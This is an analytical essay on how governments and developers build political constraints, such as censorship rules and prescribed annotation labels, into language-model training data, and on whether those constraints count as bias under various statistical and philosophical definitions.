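# Deliberate Political Constraints in AI Training Data, and Whether They Count as Bias

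## How political rules get into training data

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It is trained first on a vast body of ordinary text, then on a much smaller set of training data, made up of examples and ratings, that turns it into an assistant. Annotators write, label and rate the examples by following an annotation guideline, which is a set of written instructions describing what a good answer looks like. In some projects, another model does this work under similar instructions.

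Much of a typical guideline deals with accuracy, clarity and tone, but some guidelines also contain political constraints. These are deliberate rules about how to treat a political subject, such as which answer to prefer, which topics to mark as sensitive and what to leave out. China has a national standard for annotation. In the draft, "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, according to *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the United States, Apple's instructions for annotators list Taiwan, Crimea and Kashmir as sensitive, according to a Politico report described in 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. Apple denies any change of policy.

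Rules like these raise three questions. Is such a rule a form of bias, or only a choice that some people dislike? How can anyone distinguish its effects from ordinary labelling mistakes, and detect the rule when a model's guideline is secret? When is it legitimate for a government or company to impose one?

Suppose that countries C and D both claim a territory T, and that a developer's guideline contains this line: "for questions about disputed territory T, rate higher the answer that calls it part of country C". This line governs ratings, but a developer with the same aim could intervene at any other stage of a model's production. Interventions at different stages vary a good deal in cost and in how deeply they affect the model. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares the stages on both points, as part of an argument that the techniques for making models behave as intended also serve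 censors.

### Bulk text and its filtering

In the first stage, pre-training, developers gather text from the web, books and other sources and train the model to predict it. Before training, they remove duplicates, personal data, adult sites and low-quality pages, using lists of banned words and domains and classifiers, which are smaller models that score each document.

At this stage, a developer applies a political rule by deleting text. To favour C's claim to T, a developer could drop every page that contains the phrase "independent T". Keyword lists work well against particular names and events, but removing a viewpoint, such as every document that treats D's claim as sound, takes a classifier and more skill. According to Ball and Hackemann, filtering bulk text is the most expensive place to intervene, since changing the filter means retraining the model from scratch, and also the deepest.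 A model cannot reproduce information that was absent from its bulk text unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it.

Developers mainly decide which political rules get into training data, since only they control the whole pipeline. In the clearest example in Ball and Hackemann, the *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Chinese AI companies begin by weeding out "problematic" information and compiling keywords that violate "core socialist values". The state can also add text. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

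Governments can also shape training data indirectly, because a state that censors its own web changes what every developer in the world can collect in that language. Ball and Hackemann give this as the reason Western models censor themselves when users write in simplified Chinese. The state censored the source text deliberately, but the Western developers wrote no rule about China and reproduced the constraint by accident.

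### Fine-tuning data

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on fine-tuning data, which consists of example questions paired with answers for it to imitate. The classic account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts, a tiny amount of text compared with the pre-training data.

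In fine-tuning, annotators apply a political rule through the answers they write. Under a rule favouring C, an annotator asked about T writes that T is part of C, and the model learns to produce that answer. The rule may instead require a refusal, an answer that openly declines the request. Ball and Hackemann write that China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare thousands of test prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. A developer facing that test has an obvious reason to include matching refusals in its fine-tuning data.

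Democratic countries have political rules of this sort too, and sometimes make them public. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss public model whose makers wrote an eleven-article charter based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. They then asked 163 Swiss residents how far they agreed with it. The fine-tuning data contain 226 questions and answers based on the charter, out of about four million examples. This small a share probably has little effect by itself, but the charter has a larger role in the next stage.

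### Preference data

Comparing two answers is much quicker than writing a good one, so preference data consist of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, the answer the annotator preferred and the answer the annotator rejected. The clause about T applies at this stage.

The prompt asks which country T belongs to. Answer A states that T is part of C. Answer B explains that C and D both claim T and describes who administers it. Suppose 70% of annotators would choose B as the more informative answer if left to their own judgment. The clause requires them to choose A, which makes A the prescribed label, meaning the one the guideline dictates regardless of the annotator's own choice. The dataset then gains a record containing the prompt, with A marked as preferred and B as rejected. The record includes neither the clause nor the annotator's own opinion, so anyone who later opens the dataset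 can't distinguish it from a sincere preference for A.

One clause can generate many such records. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

The developer next trains a reward model on the pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the usual construction: take a language model, remove its final output layer and add a new one that returns a single number, the reward. The standard formula linking rewards to choices goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

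P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The left side of the equation is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The terms r(A) and r(B) are the rewards the model assigns to two answers to the same prompt. The sigmoid function, σ, converts the difference between these rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, a large positive difference gives a value near 1, and a large negative difference gives a value near 0. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it, so a reward of zero doesn't mean that an answer is neutral.

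Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities match the choices in the data as closely as possible. If annotators obey the clause 95% of the time, the best fit has σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.95, and solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.9

in favour of the prescribed answer. Without the clause, with only 30% choosing A, the gap would have been ln(0.30/0.70), about −0.85. The clause has reversed the sign and more than tripled the size. Obedience of 75% would produce a gap of 1.1, and obedience of 99% a gap of 4.6.

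In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version it started as. Ouyang and colleagues write the weight of this penalty as β. In the idealised solution, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). If the model was equally likely to give either answer before this step, then with β = 1 the odds become 19 to 1, which matches how often the annotators followed the rule. With β = 0.5, the odds become 361 to 1, so the model can end up almost never breaking a rule that annotators broke one time in twenty.

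Real training is less tidy than this arithmetic, because a reward model has to generalise from the questions in its data to the ones that users ask, but the arithmetic shows why instructions to annotators matter so much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, points out that preference data are judgments made under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, rather than ground truth like the answers to mathematics problems. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues accordingly say that the model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly its annotators and researchers, and do not claim that it captures "human values".

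Hiring more annotators does not remove the problem, because an instruction that everyone received does not cancel out in a large pool as individual quirks tend to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that even without any instruction, pooling many people's comparisons fails to recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on whom the developer sampled and how the method weighs them. The same survey adds that this difficulty also affects direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. A model trained this way would learn the clause about T as readily as one trained with a reward model.

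The annotator can itself be a language model. For the Swiss model, the developers first had Qwen3-32B, a language model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, pick out the ideologically controversial prompts in an existing collection. Which prompts count as controversial is open to dispute. Qwen matched human labels 73% of the time, and the human volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52% of the items. Adding prompts from two other datasets brought the controversial set to 72,698. The same Qwen model then read the full charter and scored each candidate answer from 1 to 9 for adherence to it, so the charter reached the Swiss model through Qwen's interpretation. *Apertus* reports tests of Qwen's scoring on answers that the team had deliberately degraded. These tests check whether Qwen recognises poor quality but provide little evidence of how it interprets a political clause.

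A political rule doesn't have to take a side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) starts from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and keeps those with a clear left and right side. For each issue, it generates four requests, which ask for an explanation of how good the left-wing position is, how bad it is, and the same for the right, in order to train a model to help equally with both. This rule is also deliberate, and someone still has to decide which issues have two sides and what those sides are.

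### Controls added at deployment

After training, whoever runs the model as a service can add controls around it. The simplest is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. For territory T, it might read "Describe T as part of C." An operator can write or delete such an instruction in a minute. Ball and Hackemann rate these controls as the easiest to apply and the most superficial, because they leave the underlying model unchanged.

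Even a superficial change, such as a short rule in a prompt, can have strong effects, including on subjects its author did not have in mind. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and the shifts that followed apparently came from edits to its system prompt. One instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also triggered antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler.

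An output filter, by contrast, is a separate program that inspects the user's question or the model's answer and blocks what it classifies as unacceptable. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced with a refusal. This suggests that a filter acted after the model had finished.

Safety filters have their own training data and guidelines. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter trained on more than 1.19 million labelled samples, with a category named "Politically Sensitive Topics". The report defines this category narrowly, as the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this risks deception or harm. In practice the filter flags more than this. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for Taiwan, examined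 21 harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard had flagged in its strict mode and found that 18 touched on politics. One was a request for a neutral analysis, in the voice of Taiwan's president, of what the war in Ukraine means for relations with China. Nothing in the published definition calls for blocking that request. The mismatch could come from an unpublished instruction, the labels or the classifier's own errors, and these 21 prompts cannot show which.

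### Rules in the weights and rules on the server

Pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training all change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that fine-tuning and preference training alter the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, and so rejects the common picture of a neutral model with a layer of restrictions on top. The preference for "T is part of C" is not stored in a separate file, so anyone who copies the weights copies the preference too. A filter or a system prompt, by contrast, sits on the operator's server, and someone who downloads the weights does not receive it.

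The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has both kinds of constraint. Lin describes server-side filters in the official app that interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that political refusals and set answers persist when people run R1 privately, without those filters. Asked about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement that Taiwan has always been part of China. This closely matches what the clause about T would produce, although it is impossible to tell from the output alone which stage of training caused it.

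Political rules in a model's training data could reach many users. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen has been downloaded more than 3 billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it. In a joint report arguing for an American alternative to Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that carry the original training without disclosing where the model came from.

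That warning applies to unmodified copies of the model, but less so as the weights change. Anyone who has the weights can retrain them, and Lin reports that independent groups have reduced R1's political refusals this way while keeping its reasoning ability. Distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's answers, passes on the constraint unevenly. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model distilled from DeepSeek that spoke of "internment-type facilities" for Uyghurs. Earlier, Fortune (2025) ran a small distilled version of R1 on a laptop and got answers about Tiananmen and Xi Jinping that the online service withheld. But the laptop version had different weights as well as no server filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing that requires running the original weights without the filter, which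 only an open-weight release allows. Lin notes that with a closed model, outsiders cannot tell trained behaviour from the effects of a filter.

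## What "bias" means, and which meanings cover a deliberate rule

Whether a political constraint counts as bias depends on what the model's output should match. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers define "bias" differently, and they disagree about what that standard is and whether calling something biased is in itself a criticism.

In an excerpt from his book *Bias* in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly traces current uses of the word to the English game of bowls. The earliest relevant kind of bias was deliberate, since makers in the 1500s weighted one side of each ball, usually with lead, so that it would roll in a curve.

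### Statistical bias and the choice of target

In statistics, bias has an exact definition, which *How to Shift Bias*, a paper on machine learning, gives as the difference between an estimator's expected value and the thing being estimated:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

The expected value, E, is the average result over many repetitions. An estimator that is always slightly too high is biased, but one with large errors in both directions can have zero bias if those errors cancel out.

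Take again the comparison between answer A, "T is part of C", and answer B, which describes both countries' claims. Score a label 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if the annotator picks B. When annotators obey the clause 95% of the time, the average label is 0.95. The bias then depends on the target:

- If the target is the guideline, the right label is 1 and the bias is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. With perfect obedience, it is zero.
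- If the target is factual accuracy, and B is the more accurate answer, the right label is 0 and the bias is +0.95. With perfect obedience, it reaches 1, the largest value possible.
- If the target is the annotators' own judgment, 30% would have picked A unaided, and the bias is 0.95 − 0.30 = +0.65.

The three calculations use the same labels and differ only in the reference standard they compare those labels with. A developer who reports that the labels are almost perfect and a critic who calls them badly biased may therefore agree about every record in the dataset.

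*How to Shift Bias* also works out what happens as a built-in preference gets stronger. The paper is about learning algorithms, but its arithmetic carries over to annotators. Let s be the share of comparisons that the rule decides, and p the rate at which annotators choose wrongly when left to themselves. The size of the bias is then

(1 − s)p if the rule matches the truth, and
(1 − s)p + s if it does not.

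With no rule, s is 0 and both expressions equal p. At full strength, s is 1, so the first expression falls to 0 and the second rises to 1. For T, with B as the accurate answer, p is 0.30. A clause that decides about 93% of comparisons then produces the bias of 0.95 found above.

A deliberate rule on a political subject can remove bias, for instance when most annotators hold a false belief about a treaty and the guideline gives them the correct terms. If every annotator follows the rule fully, their labels agree perfectly whether the rule is right or wrong, so agreement among annotators is no evidence that the labels are accurate.

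All of this assumes that there is a true value. The question of who administers T has a true answer that someone can look up, but the question of who ought to have T may not.

### Definitions that bring in a norm

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), still a standard reference, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. A program that denies credit to people who rarely pay their bills discriminates systematically, but it isn't biased, because the grounds are reasonable. It would be biased if it also marked down applicants with ethnic surnames, since that is unfair.

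The clause about T is systematic, but it is harder to say whom it discriminates against. Nobody loses a loan or a job, though the people of D might reasonably complain that a widely used product leaves out their side of a dispute. Whether that omission is unfair depends on the merits of the dispute and on what users are entitled to expect. This definition can't settle an argument about the clause, because anyone who applies it must first decide whether the clause is unfair.

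Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as any "deviation from a standard", whether or not it is unfair. They describe this as an older, more neutral use of the word. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of another kind, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In one of their examples, a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may have no statistical bias compared with driving there, but it is statistically biased if its makers meant it for the whole United States.

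Danks and London also discuss training data that developers have biased deliberately. Suppose a hospital system learns to allocate care from the records of a society that has treated some groups badly. A system that learned those records faithfully would repeat the bad treatment, so the developers might instead train it on data that show the distribution they want. The system is then biased by a statistical standard so that it can be unbiased by a moral one. Whether that is acceptable is a separate question, which they say people must answer all things considered.

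By this definition, the clause about T deviates from accuracy and conforms to the guideline. It may also conform to a legal standard, C's law. Danks and London conclude that a bare accusation of bias is "uninformative" because it doesn't specify the norm, the size of the deviation or whether the deviation is objectionable. That seems right, and a bare denial is uninformative for the same reason.

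Kelly's account is more demanding. On his "norm-theoretic" view, bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Kishore's 2024 review of *Bias*). Kelly (2022) explains the idea in *Bias* with three archers. One usually hits the target, another misses in every direction, and the third regularly misses low and to the left because of a hitch in his shooting form. The third archer resembles a biased person. Statistical bias is the special case in which the norm is truth or accurate estimation.

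Kelly counts only genuine norms, meaning those that people have good reason to follow, so mere custom is not enough. A couple who share the housework equally in a society that expects women to do it are departing from a social norm, but they are not biased. An annotation guideline is a set of expectations that a company or government has written down. On Kelly's account, obeying it does not show that an annotator is unbiased, any more than obeying the housework custom would show that a couple is.

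Critics have found systematic departures that don't look like bias. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a basketball referee who consistently misapplies one rule to both teams equally, and who seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly anticipates such cases, including someone who always mispronounces a word, and replies that he is trying to sharpen the concept usefully, not to define it for every use. He also gives a large role to symmetry, the idea that people should treat like cases alike. Because the clause about T is not symmetrical between C and D, as the referee's mistakes are between the teams, this objection does little to defend the clause against the charge of bias.

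Other philosophers define bias without treating it as a fault. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, contrasts Kelly's view with a functional account that she and Louise Antony have developed. Evidence often fits several conclusions equally well, and on this account a bias is whatever steers a person or machine towards one of them. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, so we see shaded circles on a flat page as bumps and hollows. A learning algorithm likewise needs assumptions that go beyond its data to generalise to new cases. Some biases in this sense are harmful and others are indispensable. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, compares them to a biased coin. There is nothing wrong with the coin, but it would be wrong to bet with it against people who assume it is fair.

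Philosophers disagree about whether this neutral use is legitimate. Berker argues in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) that we should be suspicious of the idea that "bias" has any non-pejorative sense. If he is right, no one can call the clause biased without criticizing it. Kelly holds in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that some non-evaluative uses are legitimate. A writer can avoid the problem by naming the standard and saying separately whether departing from it is bad.

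### Power instead of bias

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, object to the vocabulary of bias. They propose that research on datasets move beyond "bias-oriented framings" and examine power, including the historical inequities, working conditions and assumptions about knowledge that shape data. "Studying up" means studying the people who hold power.

The clause about T shows why someone might want this change. An annotator may think B is better but mark A because the client's instructions require it and the client pays. A researcher looking for bias might suspect that the annotator is prejudiced, or that the developer hired too many people from C, and recommend recruiting more from D. The new recruits would also mark A because of the clause. The useful facts are who wrote the clause, what happens to annotators who ignore it, and whether anyone outside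 the company can challenge it.

But we can't identify what is wrong with the labels by looking at power alone. A client uses the same authority to make annotators reject slurs, give the correct date of a treaty or use metric units. If we consider only who imposed the rule on whom, these rules look much the same as the clause about T. We still need a standard to say that the clause makes the data worse and that the rule about dates makes them better.

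The two descriptions are compatible, and some researchers already combine them. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) proposes a "bias-aware methodology" for language research, in which researchers define the bias they are studying and examine power relations. Where the people affected can't take part in the research, they write a "data biography" that records who owns the data, who collected it, and why, when and how it was collected. Preference data normally contain no trace of the guideline, but a data biography could preserve the clause itself. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives a reason to consider both subjects. Collecting more data about an underrepresented group may balance a dataset, but it may also mean collecting data unethically from people who already have little say.

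Miceli and colleagues call for dialogue between research on bias and research on power. Their argument is strongest as a warning that techniques for correcting annotators' prejudices target the wrong people when a client has dictated the labels.

### Whether intention matters

Two datasets about T could match record for record even though annotators produced the first by following the clause, while the second came from a developer who had no such clause but hired all the annotators in C, where people sincerely prefer answer A. A model trained in the same way on either dataset would learn the same thing. The datasets have the same statistical bias and deviate equally from any standard that applies to the labels. Friedman and Nissenbaum allow for both cases, since they say existing social bias can enter a system through conscious effort or without anyone noticing.

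Intention affects blame. Kishore reports that Kelly contrasts a liar with someone who misleads an audience by mistake. Both depart from the norm of telling the truth, but only the liar is to blame. Kishore objects that the example fits Kelly's account badly, because someone who lies to everybody shows no systematic pattern. The objection has less force against a political constraint, whose effects all run in one direction, but being deliberate and being systematic are still different properties.

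Some technical work defines its scope partly by intention. Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth describe a draft standard on algorithmic bias, from the engineering association IEEE, that is meant to help developers avoid "unintended" and "unjustified" outcomes. That scope is sensible for a document that helps companies catch their own oversights. It would be a poor definition of bias, because a lender that excluded an ethnic group on purpose would then be less biased than one that did so by accident.

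Intention also matters because it affects which standard is appropriate. Danks and London judge the Pittsburgh car by its intended area of use, and they have a separate category, "transfer context bias", for systems that people use outside the setting they were built for. A car trained for American roads would perform badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. If C's foreign ministry commissions a model to draft statements of C's official position, the job requires rating answer A higher. If a company later uses the same weights in a general encyclopedia for readers everywhere, the appropriate standard changes even though the labels don't. The developer's purpose is therefore evidence about what to compare the model with, but it can't be the only evidence, or every developer could choose a standard that its own product was sure to meet.

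### Specification or clearest case

Some people would say that a deliberate rule is a specification, so it cannot be a bias. Every guideline sets preferences, such as short answers or a polite tone, and a model that follows them is working as designed. A children's encyclopedia uses different language from one written for adults, but it isn't biased against adults. On this view, the clause about T helps define a good answer for this product. Because the guideline determines which answers are correct, a label that follows it cannot deviate from the correct answer.

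The argument is too broad, because it would let a bank write "reject applicants from D" into its guideline and call the resulting model unbiased. Kelly's requirement that norms be genuine rules this out, since writing a rule down does not give anyone a good reason to follow it. Danks and London don't support the argument either. They approve of a rule that prevents an autonomous weapon from firing near protected historical sites, but they still call its effect a bias. A narrower version of the argument still holds: a specification is not a bias where no right answer exists apart from it. That would cover a rule about tone, and perhaps some rules about contested values.

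The opposite view is that a deliberate rule is the clearest case of bias. An observer has to infer an ordinary prejudice from a pattern of errors, but with a deliberate rule, someone has written down the direction of the errors in advance. Johnson describes several fictional evaluators who reject a woman's application to study mathematics. One has published books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking, another sincerely says she believes in equality but finds the applicant "less suitable" for reasons she can't explain, and a third is a program trained on past admissions. The first evaluator is the most like a written rule, and older theories of bias took him as their model.

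Someone's decisions can be biased even if they are following orders. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a basketball referee who must fix a championship game or terrorists will murder his family. Morality requires him to obey, but his calls are still biased. An annotator who follows the clause to keep a job is in a similar position, though the threat is much milder.

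This doesn't mean that the annotator, who may have no opinion about T, is prejudiced. Kelly argues that people, processes and outcomes can each be biased, and that a whole can be biased even when none of its parts is. One can therefore call a guideline and its dataset biased without accusing the annotators of prejudice.

The second view lacks an argument that the clause departs from a genuine norm. The fact that someone wrote the rule down shows that its effects are systematic, but not that they are wrong. When the norm is clear, as with a checkable fact, I expect few people would deny that departing from it is bias.

 

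Where people disagree about the norm itself, the first view keeps much of its force.

### Rules on values, facts and silence

The clause about T combines several rules. "T is part of C" can mean that C governs the territory or that it has the right to, and preferring this answer to B also removes D's claim from view. A developer could write these as separate instructions:

- A value rule: prefer the answer that says C has the better claim to T.
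- A fact rule: prefer the answer that says C administers T.
- A silence rule: prefer the answer that does not mention D's claim.

The fact rule is the easiest to judge. If C does administer T, the rule has no statistical bias, even if its author had political motives. If D has administered T for forty years, the rule produces false labels that all favour one side, so it is biased by the standard of accuracy.

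The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argues that the genuine norm for belief is to follow the evidence, so people who once thought the sun went round the earth were mistaken but not biased. Someone who wrote the fact rule from an outdated atlas that seemed reliable would have a similar defence. That defence would not cover someone who knew about D's administration, even though the labels would be equally inaccurate, because the rule would then depart from the evidence as well as the truth.

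Value rules have no agreed true value to measure against. A researcher can still calculate how far the labels lie from public opinion or from the annotators' own choices, but a majority view about who deserves T isn't correct just because most people hold it. Another standard, Kelly's symmetry norm, requires a model to treat the two claims alike, but only if they are alike in the relevant respects. If D's claim rests on a forged treaty, giving both claims equal weight would be a mistake. So whether the value rule is biased depends on the merits of the dispute, which the two sides disagree about.

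Kelly calls this the perspectival character of bias attributions. Someone convinced that C is right will tend to see an even-handed answer as biased towards D, and someone on D's side will see the clause as biased towards C. Danks and London make a similar point about self-driving cars. Some people think a car should minimise total casualties, and others think it may put its passengers first, so any design will seem biased to somebody. Even a rule that a model must help the political left and right equally is a value rule, with symmetry as its reference standard.

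Silence rules can be biased without producing any false statements. Suppose users ask 100 questions about T, and an accurate answer would help C's case in 50 of them and D's in the other 50. A model that answers the first 50 truthfully and declines the rest makes no factual errors, but every answer it gives helps C. Its bias is zero if measured by the accuracy of its statements, but as large as it could be if measured by how well its answers represent the relevant facts. Kelly allows for this when he writes that a wholly true account can be biased, and that a news organisation might be biased even if its coverage of each event it reports were perfectly fair.

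A model that declined all 100 questions, by contrast, would treat C and D alike. It would be harder to accuse of favouritism, though its silence might still help whichever country already controls the territory. The *Notre Dame* review cites a player's remark that the football coach Vince Lombardi treated everyone the same, "just like dogs". Equal treatment can be unbiased and still be bad, and a model that refuses to discuss any territorial dispute is of little use to someone trying to understand one.

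Real outputs often mix the three. For example, DeepSeek-R1's stock reply about Taiwan's independence movement is that Taiwan has always been part of China. "Always" makes this a checkable historical claim, but the reply also takes a side on sovereignty and leaves out the history the user asked for. A critic who calls the reply biased could mean any of these, and each needs different evidence.

The table applies the main definitions to the three kinds of rule.

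| Definition | Value rule | Fact rule | Silence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bias | No agreed true value; measurable only against a chosen target, such as public opinion | Zero if the rule is true, large if it is false | Can be zero for the accuracy of each statement and large for coverage of the relevant facts |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum: systematic, unfair discrimination | Biased if favouring C is unfair to the people of D | Biased if the falsehood unfairly disadvantages a group | Biased if the omission unfairly disadvantages a group |
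| Danks and London: deviation from a standard | Biased against a standard of even-handedness, unbiased against the guideline | Biased against accuracy if the rule is false | Biased against completeness, though possibly not against accuracy |
| Kelly: systematic departure from a genuine norm | Depends on whether a genuine norm requires equal treatment of the claims | Biased if the rule departs from truth or evidence in one direction | Biased if the omissions favour one side, even when every statement is true |
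| Johnson: whatever steers a choice that the evidence leaves open | A bias in a neutral sense | Fits poorly where the evidence already settles the answer | A bias in a neutral sense, since it selects among true statements |
| Miceli and colleagues: power in place of bias | Who imposed the rule, and who could contest it | The same questions, with accuracy left to another standard | The same questions, including who benefits from the omission |

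## How a prescribed label differs from an annotation error

An annotation error is a label that departs from the guideline, so a label that the guideline prescribes can't be one. In the running example, the clause about territory T prescribes answer A, so an annotator who marks answer B makes an error, even though B is more informative.

Companies measure annotation errors against their own guidelines. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, studied 42,611 ratings of music, video and app search results. They counted a rating as an error if an expert auditor found that it violated the guideline, and the experts who supplied the correct ratings had helped to develop that guideline. This makes sense for a company that wants consistent ratings, but it doesn't help an outsider tell whether a surprising label about T came from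 a tired annotator, an annotator's own politics or a rule.

### Where an unexpected label can come from

Annotation errors are usually classed as random or systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines systematic error as a consistent departure from the intended concept. A developer who intended the clause about T would find neither kind of error in the labels that the clause produces.

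Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a finer breakdown, which they adapt from survey research and psychological testing. They write an annotator's error on an item as a sum:

error = β + ρ + σ

The term β is the difficulty of the item, which affects every annotator. The term ρ covers an annotator's stable tendencies, such as strictness or an ideological leaning, and σ is a momentary slip caused by tiredness or distraction. For subjective tasks, a further term, δ, covers an annotator's considered reading of an item, which can differ from other people's without being a mistake.

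An annotator who means to click B but clicks A has made a slip, and would probably choose B on a second look. An annotator who favours C in every dispute has a leaning. Two annotators who know the history equally well may disagree in good faith about whether the short or the long answer serves the user better.

Badly written instructions can also cause annotation errors. Suppose the guideline says "prefer the answer that reflects the official position" without saying whose. Most annotators might take this to mean C's position and choose A, although the writer meant the position of the United Nations. The labels could look just like those produced by the clause. But on seeing them, the writer of the vague instruction would want to fix it, while the writer of the clause would be satisfied.

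Researchers can separate errors from honest disagreement by having annotators review their own labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label in writing. The same four later judged all 1,933 combinations of label and explanation, including their own, without being told who had written each one. An annotator who rejects their own earlier label probably made an error, whereas one who still accepts it is more likely to disagree honestly with the others.

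Chew and colleagues fitted their model to these data and found that error rates varied more between items than between annotators. The odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, partly because the measure of ambiguity came from the same annotations.

Their sum has no term for a prescribed label. In the version that assumes a single true answer, they infer that answer from the annotators' consensus. If everyone obeys the clause, the consensus is A, and the model records no errors. Standard preference records have no space for written explanations. These might help identify prescribed labels, since an annotator who has to justify choosing A must either mention the clause or invent a reason.

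### Guidelines that ask for opinions and guidelines that impose one

Whether disagreement among annotators counts as error depends on what the guideline is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, which invite annotators to give their own views, from prescriptive guidelines, which tell them to apply one specified view. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive guidelines, while a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in itself, but they recommend choosing one explicitly, because a dataset that falls between the two is hard to use for either purpose.

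They tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20. One group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same decision with only a short definition.

On average, two annotators agreed 73.9% of the time in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the group with detailed guidelines and 72.5% in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. So detailed instructions can lead people with very different views of hate speech to label it almost uniformly, while a brief definition made no difference here. The clause about T is also brief, but it probably needs less explanation than a definition of hate speech because it names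 the winning answer and leaves little to interpret.

The clause is prescriptive in this sense, and so are many harmless rules. According to Röttger and colleagues, an advantage of such guidelines is that they state the chosen view in writing, so people can examine and challenge it. People outside the project can do this only if they can read the guideline. If the developer keeps it secret, the labels are still uniform, but outsiders can't hold the developer accountable for the chosen view.

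Annotators who disagree under a descriptive guideline may hold different views, but Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under a prescriptive guideline as a sign that annotators have misapplied it or that it is inadequate. To the manager of a prescriptive project, an annotator who marks B because A seems misleading looks like someone who needs more training.

### What majority voting does to a rule

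Many projects collect several labels for each item and keep the majority label. Large projects typically collect about three per item, according to *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers.

Take a yes/no question where the evidence supports "no", and three annotators who work independently. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three make the mistake:

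3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Any two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

Now add a clause that dictates "yes", and suppose that each annotator obeys it 95% of the time. The probability that the majority says "yes" is

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ = 0.993

and two annotators agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The labels are now almost always wrong by the standard of the evidence, but agreement is higher than it was when they were almost always right.

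| Annotators per item | Majority wrong, with 10% random error each | Majority carries the prescribed label, with 95% obedience each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 99.98% |

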